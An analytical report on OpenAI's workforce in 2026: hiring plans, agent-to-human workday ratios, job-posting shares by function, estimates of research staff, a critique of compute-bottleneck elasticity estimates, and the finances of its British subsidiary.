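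Altman's remarks about a dramatic slowdown are hard to reconcile with the plan for 8,000, which would nearly double the staff in a year at a company that had been growing by a factor of 1.7. He may have been describing a longer-term aim, or competition with Anthropic may have changed the plan within weeks. The two insiders may also have passed on a budget ceiling that managers did not expect to reach. Altman's remarks and the plan are both statements of intent, and the public evidence doesn't settle which one OpenAI followed.

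Later in the year, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human ones. The post also reported that the median researcher's agent use would cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Over a working year that comes to about $140,000, compared with the $200,000 at which many OpenAI salaries start. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, this spending was doubling roughly every month.

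The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they get done, so it doesn't mean that each researcher now has three extra colleagues. OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and divides it by eight hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, many of them at the same time. An agent that spends four hours on a failed approach adds half a workday. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the data leave out some agent use.

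People also still have to supervise agents. In the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that agents do worst to take up a growing share of researchers' time and to become the bottleneck. If so, agents could make an additional good researcher more valuable, and OpenAI might want to hire more researchers.

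The clearest sign of replacement is in internal support. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saved labor, but the team moved on to improving other systems, and OpenAI reported no job cuts as a result.

The best evidence that agents had not stopped recruitment by late summer is that OpenAI still had 749 open roles in August, after agents overtook human researchers in hours worked in June. The growth factor had already fallen to 1.7 before agents did much of the work, so if it stays there, their later progress need not be the cause. OpenAI will probably keep hiring but fall short of 8,000 employees, with weak revenue a more immediate constraint than automation. That constraint may not affect all jobs equally. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth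 Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company wanted employees in December to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. This gives managers more reason to approve a sales hire than a research hire whose work might take years to bring in revenue.

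## Where the new staff work: research, products, sales and offices abroad

OpenAI doesn't publish a regular breakdown of its staff by job or country, so outsiders have to piece one together from job postings, company statements, what employees say, and the financial accounts of foreign subsidiaries. The postings are the most detailed source. In March 2026 OpenAI was advertising about four times as many jobs in go-to-market (sales, marketing, partnerships and customer support) as in research.

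### What OpenAI advertises for

In the main study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs in early March 2026 by type of work. They also compared the shares of go-to-market roles with those of a year earlier.

| Share of open roles | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 |
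|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 18% | 28% | 17% | 31% |
| Part of go-to-market that helps customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| Research | Not given | 7% | Not given | 12% |
| Everything else | Not given | 65% | Not given | 57% |

"Everything else" includes engineering, for which the study gives no separate share. According to the study, OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, about 3% of the total. That implies roughly 700 openings, including about 200 in go-to-market and 50 in research.

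An anonymous dashboard, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, listed 195 go-to-market roles at OpenAI in May 2026, or 29% of the total. The dashboard is a weak source, but its go-to-market share is close to Epoch AI's. It also listed 70 roles in model infrastructure, 60 in hardware and chips, and 58 in trust and safety, each about a tenth of the total. Epoch AI now archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings daily, and it updated the archive on November 25, 2026, so researchers can extend the comparison beyond the spring.

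These are shares of job openings, and the shares of staff could be very different. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's 4,500 employees worked in go-to-market in March 2026. If the company then grew to 8,000 and hired in the same proportions as it advertised, go-to-market would be only 18% of the staff.

Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single ad for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Jobs that take longer to fill are also overrepresented in ads. If a company hires one researcher and one salesperson a week, but takes three weeks to fill a research job and nine to fill a sales job, its website will list three times as many sales jobs as research jobs on any given day.

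At OpenAI, the 7% figure may instead understate research hiring, because the company may hire several people through each long-running ad. According to FirstIn, the ten ads that had been open longest in August 2026 were all for technical jobs in San Francisco. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, was 3.2 years old, and another, for an alignment researcher, was two years old. But OpenAI may also have left up ads for jobs that nobody was trying to fill.

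### The jobs behind the sales growth

Most of OpenAI's go-to-market openings are for technical people. Their job titles include AI success engineer, solutions architect and forward deployed engineer, and they help customers find uses for AI and build it into their businesses. Press coverage of the plan for 8,000 staff called such people "technical ambassadors". The other go-to-market jobs, including ordinary sales and marketing, accounted for only 11% of OpenAI's openings.

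These adoption jobs made up 61% of OpenAI's go-to-market openings in both years, so the company was expanding technical support and conventional sales at about the same rate. Denain and Hutcheson write that such jobs have grown especially fast, which is true of Anthropic, where their share rose from 29% to 35%.

Denain and Hutcheson think the adoption jobs exist because customers struggle to make full use of the products. In June 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) described a race to hire forward deployed engineers as the industry moved from building models to implementing them. Competition may also contribute to the hiring. If Anthropic sends engineers to a large customer, OpenAI may have to match the offer, even if the customer could have managed alone.

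Ten of OpenAI's openings were for government sales. They covered federal civilian agencies, defense, and state and local government, and one was specifically for national security.

The postings also included jobs on new products. Fifteen were for a consumer device, and one of these described imaging software for a portable, battery-powered product. Another seven were in robotics, two were for social products and one was for a jobs platform. Work on existing products is harder to count because an infrastructure engineer may support several at once, but Denain and Hutcheson found ten product and engineering roles for improving Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

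### How many of the staff do research

Team sizes given by Jacob Hilton imply that OpenAI had about 145 researchers in August 2022, half of its staff of about 290. If researchers made up 7% of the people it added after that, about their share of its job openings in March 2026, it had about 440 researchers by that month, or 10% of its staff of 4,500. This rough estimate is probably too low, because researchers presumably made up a larger share of hires in the earlier years.

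The researchers and engineers who received bonuses in August 2025 made up about a third of the workforce of 4,500, or about 1,500 people. That is a high estimate of the research staff, because the group must have included engineers who built products.

| | August 2022 | March 2026 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 290 | About 4,500 | 2.1 |
| Research staff, low estimate | About 145 | About 440 | 1.4 |
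| Research staff, high estimate | About 145 | About 1,500 | 1.9 |

Even on the high estimate, research staff grew more slowly than total headcount. A forecaster who used total headcount to measure research labor would conclude that research labor had grown 15-fold since 2022, but it probably grew between threefold and tenfold.

Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that many OpenAI employees work in support roles, and that Google may not count people in equivalent jobs as AI staff. For example, Google's existing sales organization sells the Gemini models, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own.

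### What happens when total headcount stands in for researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, needed a count of researchers but had to use total headcount. They asked whether progress would accelerate sharply if AI systems could do AI researchers' work, or stall because the labs lacked the computing power to test all the new ideas. The answer depends partly on how easily labor can replace computing power in research.

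They took headcounts, roughly one a year, from the data vendor PitchBook. The series covers OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. PitchBook does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that the ratio between them stayed constant. They then estimated this equation:

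ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is the computing power a lab uses for research, H is its headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which labs increase computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. A value above 1 means labor and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, while a value near 0 means labs need them in fixed proportions.

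Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of computing power need not stop an acceleration. But larger models make experiments more expensive. When they measured research by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests the opposite. The first estimate is also fragile, falling to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

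The assumption of a constant ratio of researchers to total staff is doubtful for OpenAI. If researchers fell from half of the staff to a quarter, computing power per researcher rose by twice the factor calculated from total headcount. Wages were also rising relative to the price of computing power during these years, so the first model would attribute too little of the increase in computing power to prices and underestimate σ. The effect on the second model is harder to predict. The figures for research computing power were even weaker than those for headcount, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power a lab used for training.

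*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* takes half of its DeepMind data points from the series, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

Even an exact count of researchers would leave out the work of AI agents. In August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one that month. The two ratios don't show that Anthropic is ahead, because they cover different groups of staff and different kinds of agent use.

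Headcount may be becoming a worse measure of sales labor too. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic closed more sales per representative as agents spread through the company. But human attention limited the gains. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### Offices outside San Francisco

OpenAI opened its first international office in London in 2023, according to OpenAI's statement on its partnership with the British government. Dublin, Tokyo, Singapore and other cities followed.

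In March 2026, OpenAI was advertising about 200 go-to-market jobs, roughly 90 of them abroad. The United States had 55% of its open sales roles, Asia-Pacific 24% and Europe 21%. Anthropic had a larger share in Europe (29%) and a smaller one in Asia-Pacific (19%). Both companies' Asia-Pacific growth was mainly in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia, and neither was recruiting salespeople in China, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa.

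Staff in OpenAI's foreign offices do more than sales work. OpenAI was hiring two people in Singapore for hardware and operations, which Denain and Hutcheson read as a step toward manufacturing. By the spring of 2026, its roughly 200 London employees worked in research, engineering, customer support, marketing and sales, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*.

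OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. They made up about 15% of its 200 London employees, a share within the range estimated above for the whole company. Google DeepMind, its main competitor for researchers in the city, had about 2,000 people in Britain. OpenAI plans to open a permanent office in King's Cross in 2027 with room for 544 people.

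### The British accounts

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to the accounts that Ingham reported. Share awards made up £168 million of this, nearly two-thirds, and wages and salaries made up £87.3 million.

Share awards therefore averaged about £1.5 million per person in Britain, compared with $1.5 million across the whole company. The British figure is higher in dollars, but the two may not cover the same awards, because companies usually spread the cost of an award over several years. A few very well-paid researchers could also raise both averages far above what a typical employee gets.

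Anthropic's smaller, cheaper British arm grew from six people to 43 in 2024 and spent £24 million on staff, or almost £560,000 per person, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

OpenAI's British office, its oldest abroad, had an average of 110 employees in 2025, fewer than 4% of the company's staff of about 3,000 in the middle of that year. By the following April it had roughly 200. At that rate the office would double in about a year, growing somewhat faster than the company as a whole.

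Subsidiaries' accounts could show where more of OpenAI's employees work. For example, Deloitte audited the 2024 accounts of OpenAI Ireland (2025). But such accounts come out months after the year they describe.

The British accounts also give some evidence of how the work is changing.

| British subsidiary | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs | £60.7 million | £258 million |
| Research and development costs | £48.2 million | £117.8 million |
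| Administrative expenses | £64.6 million | £264.1 million |
| Turnover | £79.2 million | £293 million |

If administrative expenses include all the research and development costs, research and development fell from 75% to 45% of those expenses in a year. Research and development costs more than doubled, but the other administrative expenses rose about ninefold, from £16 million to £146 million. The company attributed its higher turnover to expanding its research and development as well as its sales and marketing. Expensive share awards can shift these percentages without any change in the number of people. Still, like the job postings, the figures suggest that research is growing but commercial work is growing faster.
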